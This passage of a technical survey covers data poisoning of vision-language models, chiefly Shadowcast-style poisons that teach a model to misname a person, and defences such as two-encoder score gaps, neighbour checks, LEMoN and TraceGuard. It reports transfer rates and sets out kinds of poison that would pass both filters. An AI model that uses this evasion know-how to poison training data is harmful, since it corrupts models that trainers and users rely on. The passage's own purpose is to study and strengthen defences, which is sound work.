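Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, tested CLIP models on perturbations made against other CLIP models, with a limit of 1/255, an eighth of Shadowcast's. Huang and colleagues used universal perturbations, each a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image, with a limit of 12/255. They tested nine CLIP-style encoders that had not been used to make the patterns. The encoders ranged from ResNets, an older type of convolutional network, to very large vision transformers, and together covered five training datasets.

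*AnyAttack* (2024) perturbed random photographs by up to 16/255 so that an encoder would match them with the caption of a different, chosen image. One of the older attacks it tested as a baseline matches the photograph's features to those of the chosen image, much as Shadowcast does. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) started from a blank white image and got an encoder to match it with a chosen class out of 1,000 by changing less than 1% of its colour values. It also tested DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions.

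| Study | Perturbation | Tested on | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 1/255, from other CLIP models | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Loss of accuracy | Up to 20% on several datasets |
| Huang and colleagues | 12/255, universal, from one encoder | Nine unseen encoders | Share of accuracy lost | 48.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | 12/255, universal, strongest version | Nine unseen encoders | Share of accuracy lost | 75.6% |
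| Huang and colleagues | 12/255, universal, strongest targeted version | Nine unseen encoders | Attacker's text is the best match | 80.4% |
| *AnyAttack* | 16/255, feature matching on CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | Chosen image's caption ranks first | 0.4% and 0.2% |
| *AnyAttack* | 16/255, strongest method | CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | Chosen image's caption ranks first | 14.8% and 12.0% |
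| Gupta and colleagues | Dots on a blank image, from CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINOv3 | Chosen class ranks first | 1.1% and 0.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Dots on a blank image, from DINOv3 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Chosen class ranks first | 0.2% |

Movement transfers well in some of these attacks. Imitation transfers much less reliably, and simple feature matching on one encoder almost never produced imitation on another, even at twice Shadowcast's limit. The 0.2% and 0.4% rates in *AnyAttack* are close to chance. The blank images in *SPOOK* transferred nearly as badly, though they succeeded 93.9% of the time on CLIP ViT-B/16 itself. They are so unlike real photographs that this result is weak evidence about poisons.

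The embeddings may have moved despite these near-zero rates. The chosen caption had to outrank all the others, so a perturbation that moved an embedding halfway would usually have counted as a failure. *AnyAttack* also paired unrelated images. The embeddings of Trump and Biden photographs start out much closer together, so a poison doesn't have to move them as far.

The 80.4% success rate for universal perturbations comes from an easier test, in which the attacker's text had to outscore only the dataset's own class names. Success was 100% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but 57.2% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Huang and colleagues also placed one perturbed image among the 3,900 in a COCO test set and searched for the attacker's text. The image ranked about 168th on average.

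#### Differences between encoders

Perturbations often transfer better in one direction than the other. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made on ResNets transferred poorly to vision transformers, while those made on vision transformers could fool ResNets. Fu and colleagues found that CLIP models with vision transformers were less affected by other models' perturbations than CLIP models with ResNets were.

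Among vision transformers, the source model's patch size and scale also seem to affect transfer. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) studied perturbations that change which patches of an image appear to support a prediction. Those made on CLIP ViT-B/32 transferred most broadly, while those made on ViT-L/14 tended to affect only that model. On ViT-L/14, perturbations from ViT-B/32 reduced the overlap between the most important patches before and after the attack to 0.63, where 1 means no change. If feature-collision poisons behave the same way, those made for LLaVA-1.5's ViT-L/14 would be unusually specific to that encoder, and an independent scorer would tend to pass them. However, Nightshade's results don't fit a simple rule about model size, since its strongest source model produced the poisons that transferred best.

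The rest of the model also affects the damage. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 have the same encoder, but the strongest universal perturbation cut their captioning scores on COCO by 53.3% and 29.6%. For BLIP2 and MiniGPT-v2, which also share an encoder, the losses were 64.1% and 28.6%. Some of the gap within each pair may come from differences in image size, but shifting an encoder's output by the same amount doesn't guarantee equal harm to the models built on it.

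Adversarial training blocks much of the transfer. Two CLIP encoders trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 lost only 6.6% and 13.4% of their accuracy to universal perturbations of 12/255. If these encoders were used as independent scorers, most poisons would probably pass the consistency check.

The effect of perturbation size is hard to assess from the table because the attack changes along with the limit. Feature matching at 16/255 did far worse than the universal perturbations at 12/255, so a larger limit alone doesn't ensure transfer.

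### The attacker's trade-off

Low transfer helps a poison get past an independent scorer but should also limit the number of models it can harm. This suggests an argument that the attacker cannot escape every consistency check:

1. A poison harms a model only if it collides with the original concept under that model's encoder.
2. A collision under an encoder lowers the consistency score computed with that encoder.
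3. A poison that harms models with many different encoders must therefore score badly with many encoders, probably including the defender's independent one.
4. A poison that collides only under the target encoder passes the independent scorer, but the defender can also score it with the target encoder.

If all four statements hold, every effective poison fails at least one of the two checks. The size of the drop in score is the weak point. If the perturbation hardly changes the embedding's length, and any sideways movement has no effect on its match with the caption, then

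$$s_H(x_p,t_d)\approx s_H(x_d,t_d)-\tau_H\big[s_H(x_d,t_d)-s_H(x_o,t_d)\big].$$

With a threshold $\theta$, the filter flags the poison only if

$$\tau_H>\frac{s_H(x_d,t_d)-\theta}{s_H(x_d,t_d)-s_H(x_o,t_d)}.$$

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the clean photograph scores 0.30, a complete collision would score 0.19 and the threshold is 0.22. The embedding has to move about 73% of the distance to a complete collision before the filter flags the pair. If the caption also fits Trump fairly well, so that a complete collision would score 0.24, the required share rises to 133%, which means that even a complete collision would pass the filter.

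### Harm without detection

The argument treats a collision as either complete or absent. With the first set of scores above, a poison that covers half the distance scores about 0.245 and passes the filter. Whether it still does harm depends on how training responds to many similar examples, not on the filter's threshold. No published experiment plots attack success against the share of the distance covered. Incomplete collisions can probably still do damage, because Shadowcast poisons generally worked when transferred to other models, though less well.

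This matters most when the attacker makes the poisons with an encoder that neither the trained model nor the defender's independent scorer uses. Suppose the attacker uses EVA-CLIP and the trainer fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5. The poisons may collide only partly under LLaVA-1.5's own encoder, which the trainer uses to score the data, and only partly under an independent encoder such as CLIP ViT-B/32. Both scores can then stay above their thresholds while the poisons still teach the model the wrong name. Statement 4 fails in this case because scoring with the target encoder no longer guarantees a strong signal.

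The 200-poison Nightshade tests suggest that an attacker can make up for weak poisons by adding more of them. If each one lowers the score only slightly, the filter will still miss most of them. In the Shadowcast scores that Li and colleagues measured, for example, the median shifted visibly, but only 2% of poisons fell below the threshold.

Partial transfer lowers the attack's success rate, and an attacker without access to the target encoder cannot measure the collision in advance. Transfer will also vary between poisons, so some may cross the threshold even if the average one does not. A single universal pattern could work on more encoders, but it would appear in every poison, and the defender could search for it.

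### Shared encoders, architectures and data

Contrary to Statement 3's assumption, an attacker can reach many models without fooling many encoders, because many models use the same encoder. A poison made for CLIP ViT-L/14 can threaten both LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo without transferring to any other encoder, and one made for EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 can threaten MiniGPT-v2, InstructBLIP and BLIP2. Most independent scorers would accept such a poison.

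Shared encoders can also confuse the defender. MiniGPT-v2 and BLIP2 have different names and developers but use the same encoder, so a trainer who scores MiniGPT-v2's data with BLIP2's encoder is scoring with the target encoder. This helps a filter that looks for one low score, because the collision should be nearly complete in that encoder. However, a method that needs one fooled encoder and one that still represents the image correctly would not work.

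A similar architecture doesn't ensure transfer. CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 differ mainly in patch size, yet the feature-matching baseline in *AnyAttack* and the blank images in *SPOOK* both almost completely failed to transfer between them. The CLIP encoders in *AnyAttack* appear to be OpenAI's, in which case they also shared training data.

Training data influences which perturbations work. Huang and colleagues made universal perturbations for CLIP encoders fine-tuned on satellite and aerial images. The patterns resembled such images, even when they were optimised on ordinary photographs. Two encoders trained on the same data may therefore share weaknesses. But the average rates for the nine encoders don't show how much of the transfer comes from shared data, because the architectures differ too.

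Names and training histories are a poor guide to whether two encoders are independent. A defender can test for independence by perturbing a few hundred photographs against the likely source encoder and measuring how far their embeddings move under the scoring encoder. The result applies only to the attack tested, and a different attack may transfer better.

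## Comparing the scores of two encoders

A poison that fools the target encoder but not an independent one gets different consistency scores from the two. A two-encoder check scores every pair with both encoders and flags a pair if the target encoder's score is much lower than the independent encoder's. In the invented scores used earlier, the difference is 0.10 for the poison but only 0.01 for the badly captioned clean pair. A bad caption lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect.

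### Calculating the score gap

Raw cosines from two encoders are not comparable. The threshold that keeps DataComp's top 30% of pairs is 0.038 higher with CLIP ViT-B/32 than with ViT-L/14, so a pair with exactly that rank under both encoders already has a raw difference of that size. The defender first has to put the scores on a common scale. Let $A$ be the target encoder and $B$ the independent one, and let $m_H$ and $q_H$ be the median and interquartile range of trusted clean pairs' scores under encoder $H$. Then

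$$z_H(x,t)=\frac{s_H(x,t)-m_H}{q_H},\qquad g(x,t)=z_B(x,t)-z_A(x,t).$$

The score gap is $g$, and the defender flags a pair if $g$ is higher than nearly all the gaps among trusted clean pairs. If clean scores under both encoders had a median of 0.30 and an interquartile range of 0.04, the three example pairs would have these values:

| Pair | Target encoder, $z_A$ | Independent encoder, $z_B$ | Score gap, $g$ |
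|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pair, good caption | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature-collision poison | −2.75 | −0.25 | 2.50 |
| Clean pair, bad caption | −3.00 | −2.75 | 0.25 |

Percentile ranks are an alternative that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but they compress differences at the extremes. If the scores above are normally distributed, a drop of about 0.05 in raw score takes a pair from the 2nd percentile to the 0.01th, a change of only two points. Near the median, a drop of 0.01 moves a pair by 13 points. A percentile gap would therefore tend to miss poisons whose captions scored badly to begin with, and exaggerate small disagreements about ordinary pairs.

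Subtraction helps only if the two encoders' scores on clean data are closely related. If both sets of clean scores are normal with correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the gap is $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ times that of a single standardised score, so subtracting reduces the noise only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Below that, the defender would do better with the target encoder's score alone.

The defender can avoid this problem by using the independent encoder's score to predict the target encoder's score, then flagging pairs that fall far below the prediction. The table shows how far the target encoder's score must drop, in interquartile ranges, for each method to catch 90% of poisons at a 5% false-positive rate, assuming the independent encoder's score does not change. Using the target encoder's score alone would require a drop of about 2.2 interquartile ranges.

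| Correlation on clean pairs | Drop needed with the score gap | Drop needed with a predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

### What the check depends on

The perturbation must lower the target encoder's score much more than the independent encoder's. Let $D_H$ be the drop that a complete collision would cause under encoder $H$, in interquartile ranges, and $\tau_H$ the share of the distance to the original concept that the poison covers. Compared with the unperturbed photograph, the poison's gap grows by roughly

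$$\tau_A D_A-\tau_B D_B.$$

Suppose a complete collision lowers the consistency score by 2.75 under each encoder. A poison that collides only under the target encoder then increases the difference between the two scores by 2.75. If it also moves a third of the way to a collision under the independent encoder, the difference increases by about 1.8.

The two encoders must also make similar mistakes on clean data. A file name used as a caption should score badly under almost any encoder, so the gap between the two scores should be small. But a correct French caption will produce a large gap if only the independent encoder has learned French, and a long caption may produce one if only the independent encoder can process all of it. Pairs like these would replace bad captions as the main source of false alarms.

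An encoder with a different architecture and different training data is less likely to be fooled by the same perturbation, but it will also disagree with the target encoder about more clean pairs. The robust version of CLIP from Schlarmann and colleagues looks like a good compromise. Its scores on clean pairs should stay fairly close to the original's. It also tends to pass poisons, which is a weakness when it is the only scorer but is the behavior required of the second encoder in this comparison.

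Finally, the defender needs the target encoder and a text encoder that matches it, and the collision has to affect the pooled vector.

### Comparing neighbours instead of captions

A defender without a matching text encoder can compare the images alone. For each image, the defender finds the $k$ most similar images under each encoder and calculates how much the two sets overlap:

$$o(x)=\frac{|N_A^k(x)\cap N_B^k(x)|}{k}$$

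For a Shadowcast poison, the nearest images should be photographs of Trump under the target encoder and of Biden under the independent one, so the two sets should have little overlap. The defender can use the target encoder's patch features, which the language model receives, instead of the pooled vector. The calculation does not use captions, so vague or long ones cannot hide the poison, but it also cannot detect mismatched pairs, whose images are unaltered.

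The choice of comparison images matters a great deal. If a small fine-tuning set contains no clean photographs of Trump or Biden, a poison's nearest neighbours under both encoders would be the other poisons. The target encoder gives them all Trump-like features, and the independent encoder groups them because they are all photographs of Biden. With 50 poisons and $k=10$, two random sets of 10 from the other 49 would overlap by about 20% on average, and the real neighbours could overlap much more. Comparing each image with a separate collection of trusted photographs avoids this, but the collection must cover both concepts, and the defender doesn't know which ones the attacker chose.

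Measuring how crowded an image's neighbourhood is under one encoder is not a substitute for comparing the scores of two. When Li and colleagues tried the single-encoder measure, it flagged 3% of the Shadowcast poisons at a 5% false-positive rate. But it flagged 75% of MP-Nav's poisons, probably because that attack selects images that are close together.

### Evidence from adversarial images at test time

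The use of disagreement between models to detect altered images comes from research on test-time attacks, in which the attacker perturbs an image to fool a trained model. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) compared the outputs of a small handwritten-digit classifier with those of a triplet network, which was trained differently, to place images of the same digit close together. The triplet network classified a new image by its similarity to 50 stored examples of each digit. The detector flagged an image if the two models' probabilities for the classifier's top digit differed by 0.4 or more.

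The classifier and the triplet network agreed on about 91% of clean images. With one simple attack, 1,060 images made to fool the classifier also fooled the triplet network, but the detector missed only 70 of them. Fooling both models usually doesn't defeat the detector, because it fails only if they predict the same wrong digit.

Adam and colleagues also reduced transfer by training pairs of classifiers so that the pixel changes that most affected one had little effect on the other. An attack on one model also fooled the other at a median rate of about 17%, compared with 92% for pairs trained to respond to the same changes. They suggest building a detector from a second model that gives the same answers as the first but responds to different pixel changes. Detecting poisons by a score gap likewise requires two encoders with high agreement on clean data and low transfer between them.

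*Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) presents Argos, a later detector that checks the image against the classifier's predicted label. Argos uses an image generator to redraw parts of each picture according to that label. If the label is wrong, the redrawn parts clash with the rest of the image.

Two detectors from 2026 use CLIP. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) perturbed images to fool four ordinary classifiers, then measured each image's similarity to ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They combined the ten similarities into one score using only 200 clean images and no examples of attacks.

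In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) instead attacked the same CLIP-style model that they used for detection. They measured each image's similarity to 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. They calculated 43 features from these similarities and from how the similarities changed when the image was slightly shifted or blurred. They then trained a small network on these features to separate clean images from attacked ones.

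Both 2026 papers report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Main results | Attackers who know the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | About 91% agreement on clean images | 94–97% accuracy on two simpler attacks, 64–85% on the strongest |
| Kiani and colleagues | 80.7% of attacks detected on average, at 5% false positives | 71% detected on CIFAR-10, 45% on a subset of ImageNet |
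| Krakover and colleagues | Average AUROC of 85–93%, depending on the classifier | Not tested |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | AUROC of 91% to nearly 100% | AUROC of 77–86% |

In one of the easier settings, the detector from Vashagh and Razavi-Far caught 92.85% of attacked images at a 5% false-positive rate. It also detected kinds of attack that were not in its training data, with an AUROC of at least 90%. Attackers who knew the detector still reduced its performance substantially, as they did with Argos.

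The results from Krakover and colleagues show that attacks usually affect an independent encoder too. Most of their attacks had Shadowcast's limit of 8/255 and targeted networks other than CLIP, yet CLIP's embeddings moved enough for the detector to flag the images. The detector did worst on two attacks whose changes follow the edges in the picture, with an AUROC between 63% and 86%. CLIP's embeddings can move without representing the image as the wrong object. The movement could leave the caption's score nearly unchanged, or lower it enough to narrow the gap between the two encoders' scores.

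### From test images to training data

At test time, the suspicious label comes from the fooled model and contradicts what people see, but in a poisoned training set the label is the attacker's caption, which matches what people see. If Argos used that caption to redraw a Shadowcast poison, it would draw more of Joe Biden and detect no mismatch. The defender has to include the target encoder in the check to recreate the contradiction.

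An independent encoder that is fooled in some other way is also a bigger problem here than in the digit experiment, where the models could disagree even when both were wrong. For the score gap, both encoders score the image against the same caption, so if the independent encoder no longer represents the image as Biden, its score falls whatever it represents instead. The image-only version keeps more of the original advantage because the two encoders would still find different neighbours.

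Screening training data gives the defender some advantages over screening inputs to a deployed model. An attacker may be able to try image after image against a deployed detector until one gets through, but a poisoner usually has to publish the image before the defender chooses an independent encoder. The defender can also rescore the data later with a newer encoder. Speed matters less too. With all four versions of each image, the response-profile detector takes about 30 milliseconds per image, which is under two minutes for 3,550 images and would be about 35 days on one processor for 100 million.

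However, detection rates do not carry over directly, because Kiani and colleagues left out attacks that failed to fool the classifier, as is common in this field. A poison can contribute to an attack without completely fooling anything if many others push the model in the same direction.

The closest design for training data comes from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*. They train a classifier on the suspicious data, compute each example's loss under that classifier and under CLIP, and convert both losses to percentile ranks. A high loss under CLIP suggests a wrong label. An unusually low loss under the classifier, measured after five passes through the data, suggests a backdoor trigger that makes a correct label too easy to learn. They flag examples with either sign, then retrain the classifier to remove the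 backdoor. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%.

That result is encouraging for two-model screening in general, but the method does not measure a score gap. It catches correctly labelled poisons by their triggers, which Shadowcast poisons lack. The final success rate reflects the retraining as well as the screening.

A search found no direct tests of the two-encoder check on Shadowcast-style poisons, so any claim about its performance on them is a prediction. The nearest evidence is that TraceGuard's recall on the same Shadowcast data depended heavily on the encoder. With OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, TraceGuard caught every poison but also removed 49.9% of the clean pairs, so high recall did not always mean good separation. Li and colleagues ran one encoder at a time and did not compare the encoders' scores for individual images.

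### An attacker who fools both encoders

An attacker who knows about the check can make a poison that collides under both encoders. Both encoders then represent the image as Trump, so the gap between their scores closes. Attacks on two models at once are possible. When attackers targeted the digit classifier and its detector together, the detector's accuracy fell as low as 63.5%.

At test time, a detector that looks for disagreement between two models misses the errors they share. In a training set, a double collision should make the image match its caption badly under both encoders, because the caption still names Biden. In the example, both scores would fall by 2.75 interquartile ranges, well past the 1.22 at which an ordinary consistency check flags a pair. The defender should therefore keep the ordinary check alongside the score gap. Each needs a stricter threshold than it would have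 alone, because two tests with 5% false-positive rates could together remove up to 10% of the clean pairs.

Fooling more encoders may also weaken the poison, since the attacker's perturbation budget is only 8/255. An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some support to this. They altered MP-Nav's poisons, within that limit, so that the images fitted better with their captions and neighbours under CLIP ViT-B/32. Without any filtering, the attack's success rate fell from 94.3% to 3.9%. However, they were trying to evade a different filter and do not describe any step to preserve the original collision, so a more careful attacker might lose much less.

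The reply to the objection works only for collisions that are strong enough to lower the scores. Several kinds of poison could pass both tests:

| Poison | Target encoder's score | Independent encoder's score | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong collision under the target encoder only | Low | Normal | The score gap flags it |
| Strong collision under both encoders | Low | Low | The ordinary check flags it |
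| Partial collision under both encoders | Slightly low | Slightly low | Passes both |
| Closely related concepts, or a caption that fits both | Nearly normal | Normal | Passes both |
| Collision in the patch features only | Normal | Normal | Passes both |

In the example, a poison that covers 40% of the distance under both encoders would lower each score by 1.1 interquartile ranges. That drop is too small for the ordinary check to detect, and the gap between the two scores stays at zero, so comparing them would miss the poison too.

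Even a complete collision may pass the check when the two concepts are closely related, like Shadowcast's two warning lights. The image-only version could help as long as both encoders still place pictures of the two lights in separate groups. It is also the better choice for collisions in the patch features.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could test the check with the original Shadowcast tasks and a target encoder that they name, such as LLaVA-1.5's CLIP ViT-L/14. Each poison's caption would be scored against four images:

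| Image | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| The poison | The result the defender would see |
| An unperturbed copy | How well the photograph and caption match without the attack |
| A copy with random noise of the same size | The effect of altering the pixels without aiming for a collision |
| A photograph of the original concept | The score after a complete collision |

The unperturbed copy is the most important control, and the existing studies lack it. Subtracting the poison's score from its copy's score removes the effect of caption quality, which could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the perturbation. If a filter flags the copies as often as the poisons, it is responding to photographs of politicians or to long captions. All four images should be in the same file format so that differences in compression don't affect the scores.

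The researchers would repeat the scoring with several independent encoders, including a smaller CLIP model, SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and a robust version of the target encoder. For each encoder, they should report the drop in score, how far the embedding moved towards the original concept, and the correlation with the target encoder on clean pairs. They should also report poison recall for the ordinary check, the score gap and the image-only version, each at the same false-positive rates, such as 1% and 5%.

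Two hundred poisons for each of the four tasks would be enough to tell a useless filter from a weak one, because a filter that caught none of 200 would probably have a true recall below 1.5%. At 86 seconds each, making all 800 would take about 19 hours. A further set of poisons should collide under both encoders, and the researchers should measure how well those work without any filter, because a failed attack could otherwise be mistaken for a successful evasion.

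The last step is to train separate models on the filtered data, the unfiltered data, and data with the same number of pairs removed at random, then compare the attack success rates. Random removal is a necessary control because removing clean pairs can by itself reduce an attack's success, as it did with MP-Nav.

If the poisons score much lower than their unperturbed copies under the target encoder but not under an independent one, the score gap should detect them. If they score much lower under both, the ordinary check is enough. If their scores barely drop under the target encoder, the score gap can't detect them with any second encoder, and the remaining option would be the image-only version with patch features.

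## Checking a pair against similar pairs in the dataset

The defender can check whether pairs with similar images have similar captions, rather than whether each caption fits its own image. If the perturbation fools the encoder, the images nearest to a Shadowcast poison are photographs of Trump, and their captions name Trump. The poison's caption names Biden, so it stands out. Because the defender compares captions with other captions, a vague or wordy style common throughout the dataset no longer makes a pair look suspicious.

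Like the comparison of neighbours under two encoders, this check needs clean photographs of Trump in the dataset. A poison surrounded by other poisons can look normal if there are no clean captions to compare with its own.

### Neighbour votes in image classifiers

The idea comes from defences for classifiers, where every image has a label from a fixed list. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that removes a training image if its label differs from the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. A picture of a frog with the features of an aeroplane has mostly aeroplanes around it, so the defence removes it even though its label, "frog", is correct.

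The defender has to choose $k$ large enough that the poisons can't outvote the clean images. If there are $n$ poisons, setting $k$ above $2n$ guarantees that they make up less than half of any neighbourhood. An upper limit on $n$ is enough to choose $k$.

Peri and colleagues tested this defence on the feature-collision attack from *Poison Frogs*, using CIFAR-10 and 16 sets of 50 poisons. With $k=5000$, about the number of training images in each class, it removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. None of the attacks then succeeded. A filter that removed the images furthest from the centre of their class removed only 395 poisons and 1% of the clean images.

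These conditions favoured the defender. The features came from the network under attack, which had already trained on clean data, and CIFAR-10 had thousands of clean images of the class that the poisons imitated. With 50 Shadowcast poisons, $k$ would have to be above 100, and more than 50 of those neighbours would have to be clean photographs of Trump. A fine-tuning set of about 3,500 varied scenes is unlikely to contain that many.

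Peri and colleagues made the poisons from CIFAR-10 images, so the filter could not recognise them by a difference in source, a problem that affects later tests.

### Neighbour checks for wrong captions

Captions have no fixed list of labels to vote on, but a text encoder can measure how similar two captions are. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, use this to find wrong captions. Their score for an image $x$ with caption $t$ is

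$$s=d(x,t)+\beta s_n+\gamma s_m.$$

Here $d$ is cosine distance, so the first term is an ordinary consistency check. The term $s_n$ measures how far the caption is from the captions of the $k$ nearest images:

$$s_n=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,d(t,t_j),\qquad w_j=e^{-\tau_1 d(x,x_j)}\,e^{-\tau_2 d(x_j,t_j)}.$$

The weight $w_j$ is smaller for a neighbour whose image is further away or whose own caption fits badly. The term $s_m$ does the same in reverse, comparing the image with the images paired with the nearest captions. The constants $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how much each part counts.

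In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues replaced the captions in 40% of the pairs with captions from other pairs. The table shows each method's AUROC for distinguishing wrong captions from correct ones.

| Dataset | Image–caption similarity alone | LEMoN, fixed settings | LEMoN, tuned on known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 93.8% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Flickr30k photographs | 94.8% | 93.6% | 94.5% |
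| Film posters | 85.1% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 64.1% | 66.3% | 70.4% |

With fixed settings, the neighbours improved the result only for the X-rays. Tuning the settings on labelled examples helped, and 100 to 500 examples were usually enough, but a defender looking for an unknown attack has no labelled poisons to tune on.

The tests involved wrong captions, but a theorem in the paper suggests how the method could fail on poisons. For a simplified version of $s_m$, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average difference between mislabelled and correct pairs is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of a pair's neighbours that are themselves mislabelled. A fooled encoder gives every Shadowcast poison the features of a Trump picture, so each poison acts as a mislabelled pair. If a poison's nearest captions all belong to other poisons, $p$ is 1 and the average difference is zero.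 The weights would not prevent this if the other poisons have normal consistency scores.

### TraceGuard's neighbour features

TraceGuard was designed for poisons and uses six features. The two simplest, called Neighbor Support, are close relatives of LEMoN's neighbour terms. Let $N_I(i)$ be the $k$ pairs whose images are nearest to image $i$, and $N_T(i)$ the $k$ pairs whose captions are nearest to caption $i$. With image encoder $F$ and text encoder $G$,

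$$S_{I\to T}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_I(i)}\cos\big(G(t_i),G(t_j)\big),\qquad S_{T\to I}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_T(i)}\cos\big(F(x_i),F(x_j)\big).$$

A low value of $S_{I\to T}$ means that similar images have different captions.

Neighbor Disagreement compares two ways of moving through the dataset. One goes from a pair to its nearest images, and from there to the pairs with the nearest captions. The other takes the same steps in the opposite order. Let row $i$ of the matrix $P_I$ contain pair $i$'s weights on its nearest images, scaled to add up to one, and let $P_T$ do the same for captions. Then

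$$D(i)=\big\|(P_IP_T)_{i,:}-(P_TP_I)_{i,:}\big\|_2.$$

Take a dataset with one poison, two clean Trump pairs and two clean Biden pairs, an encoder that the perturbation fools, and $k=1$:

| Pair | Nearest image | Nearest caption | Reached by image, then caption | Reached by caption, then image | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Trump 1 | Biden 1 | Trump 2 | Biden 2 | 1.41 |
| Trump 1 | Trump 2 | Trump 2 | Trump 1 | Trump 1 | 0 |
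| Biden 1 | Biden 2 | Biden 2 | Biden 1 | Biden 1 | 0 |

The two routes from the poison end at different men, so its disagreement is $\sqrt2$, the highest possible value. If we add a second poison that is the first one's nearest neighbour by both image and caption, both routes that start at the first poison also end there, and its disagreement falls to zero.

With more neighbours, a group of similar pairs can have the opposite effect. TraceGuard uses $k=10$, so each route can reach up to 100 pairs. If the two routes spread evenly over 100 pairs each, with none in common, $D$ is 0.14. If they spread evenly over only 20 pairs each, with 10 in common, $D$ is 0.22. A pair in a small, tight group can therefore have a higher disagreement than an isolated pair whose image and caption point to different subjects.

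Of the other three features, Image-Text Support Gap is large when a pair is much closer to its neighbours in image than in text, or the reverse. Text-Span Frequency records how common a caption's most frequent short phrase is in the dataset. Text-Span Erasure Gain measures how much closer a caption comes to the captions of similar images when one phrase is deleted.

### Choosing what to remove

Li and colleagues build five rankings from different combinations of the six features, because averaging all six could hide one strong signal among five weak ones. They then count how many of the rankings place each pair in the top 10%. TraceGuard selects the ranking whose top pairs have the highest counts and sets a cutoff in that ranking.

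TraceGuard considers 11 possible cuts, from the top 1% to the top 70% of the dataset. For each cut, it calculates the contrast $c$, the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. Among cuts with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one that maximises $p(c-2)$, where $p$ is the share of the dataset above the cut. If the top 5% had a contrast of 3.5 and the top 10% a contrast of 2.9, $p(c-2)$ would be 0.075 and 0.090, so TraceGuard would choose 10%.

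TraceGuard may replace this first selection with an alternative. If many of the selected pairs share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, one alternative is to remove every pair that contains the phrase. Another is to remove a small group at the top of a ranking if the feature's value drops sharply after it. TraceGuard removes the qualifying alternative with the greatest contrast, or the first selection if none qualifies.

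TraceGuard doesn't require the poison rate and uses the same settings for every attack. But it has no rule for deciding that a dataset is clean. If no cut reaches the minimum contrast, it uses the smallest cut, 1%.

### Results on Shadowcast

The table shows how well each feature separated the Shadowcast poisons from clean pairs. A positive shift means the median poison looked more suspicious than the median clean pair.

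| Feature | Median shift, in interquartile ranges | Poison recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor Disagreement | +2.93 | 90% |
| Text-Span Erasure Gain | +4.37 | 72% |
| Image-Text Support Gap | +3.86 | 70% |
| Neighbor Support, image to text | −0.45 | 17% |
| Neighbor Support, text to image | −0.13 | 6% |
| Text-Span Frequency | −1.77 | 2% |

Neighbor Disagreement alone would catch nine in ten poisons. Neighbor Support, the most direct test of whether similar images have similar captions, did poorly. The median poison's caption agreed with its image neighbours' captions slightly better than the median clean caption did. This may be because the poisons' nearest neighbours were other poisons, which is possible with $k=10$ and about 100 poisons in the dataset.

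The full method removed every poison and 7.4% of the clean pairs, whereas a plain similarity filter on the same data removed no poisons. The full method also reduced the attack's success rate from 97.17% to 0.17%. Its removal rates are consistent with TraceGuard removing exactly a tenth of a dataset of 3,439 clean pairs and 100 poisons. In that case, about 28% of the removed pairs would have been poisons, and the share would be lower if the attacker had planted fewer.

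The model's performance on clean images also fell, by 18.8 points. Li and colleagues investigated this by training models on the same data with different pairs removed:

| Pairs removed | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.17% | 90.17% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 0.17% | 72.00% |
| Only the poisons | 0.17% | 69.50% |
| Random clean pairs, as many as TraceGuard removed | 98.17% | 93.00% |

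Removing only the poisons caused an even larger drop, so the loss of clean pairs does not explain the decline. The poisons seem to have raised the score. If the clean test consisted of photographs of the destination concept, dozens of captions naming Joe Biden would have taught the model to give the expected answer. Jian and Yang measured clean performance in this way for their Trump-to-Biden task. Qwen3-VL-8B identified 68.0% of Biden photographs correctly before preference training, and 85.0% after training that included unperturbed photographs of Biden with his name. TraceGuard should therefore be compared with the model that never saw the poisons, which scored 69.5%. By that comparison, filtering did no measurable harm. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 2.5-point advantage is only weak evidence of an improvement.

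### Changing the encoder

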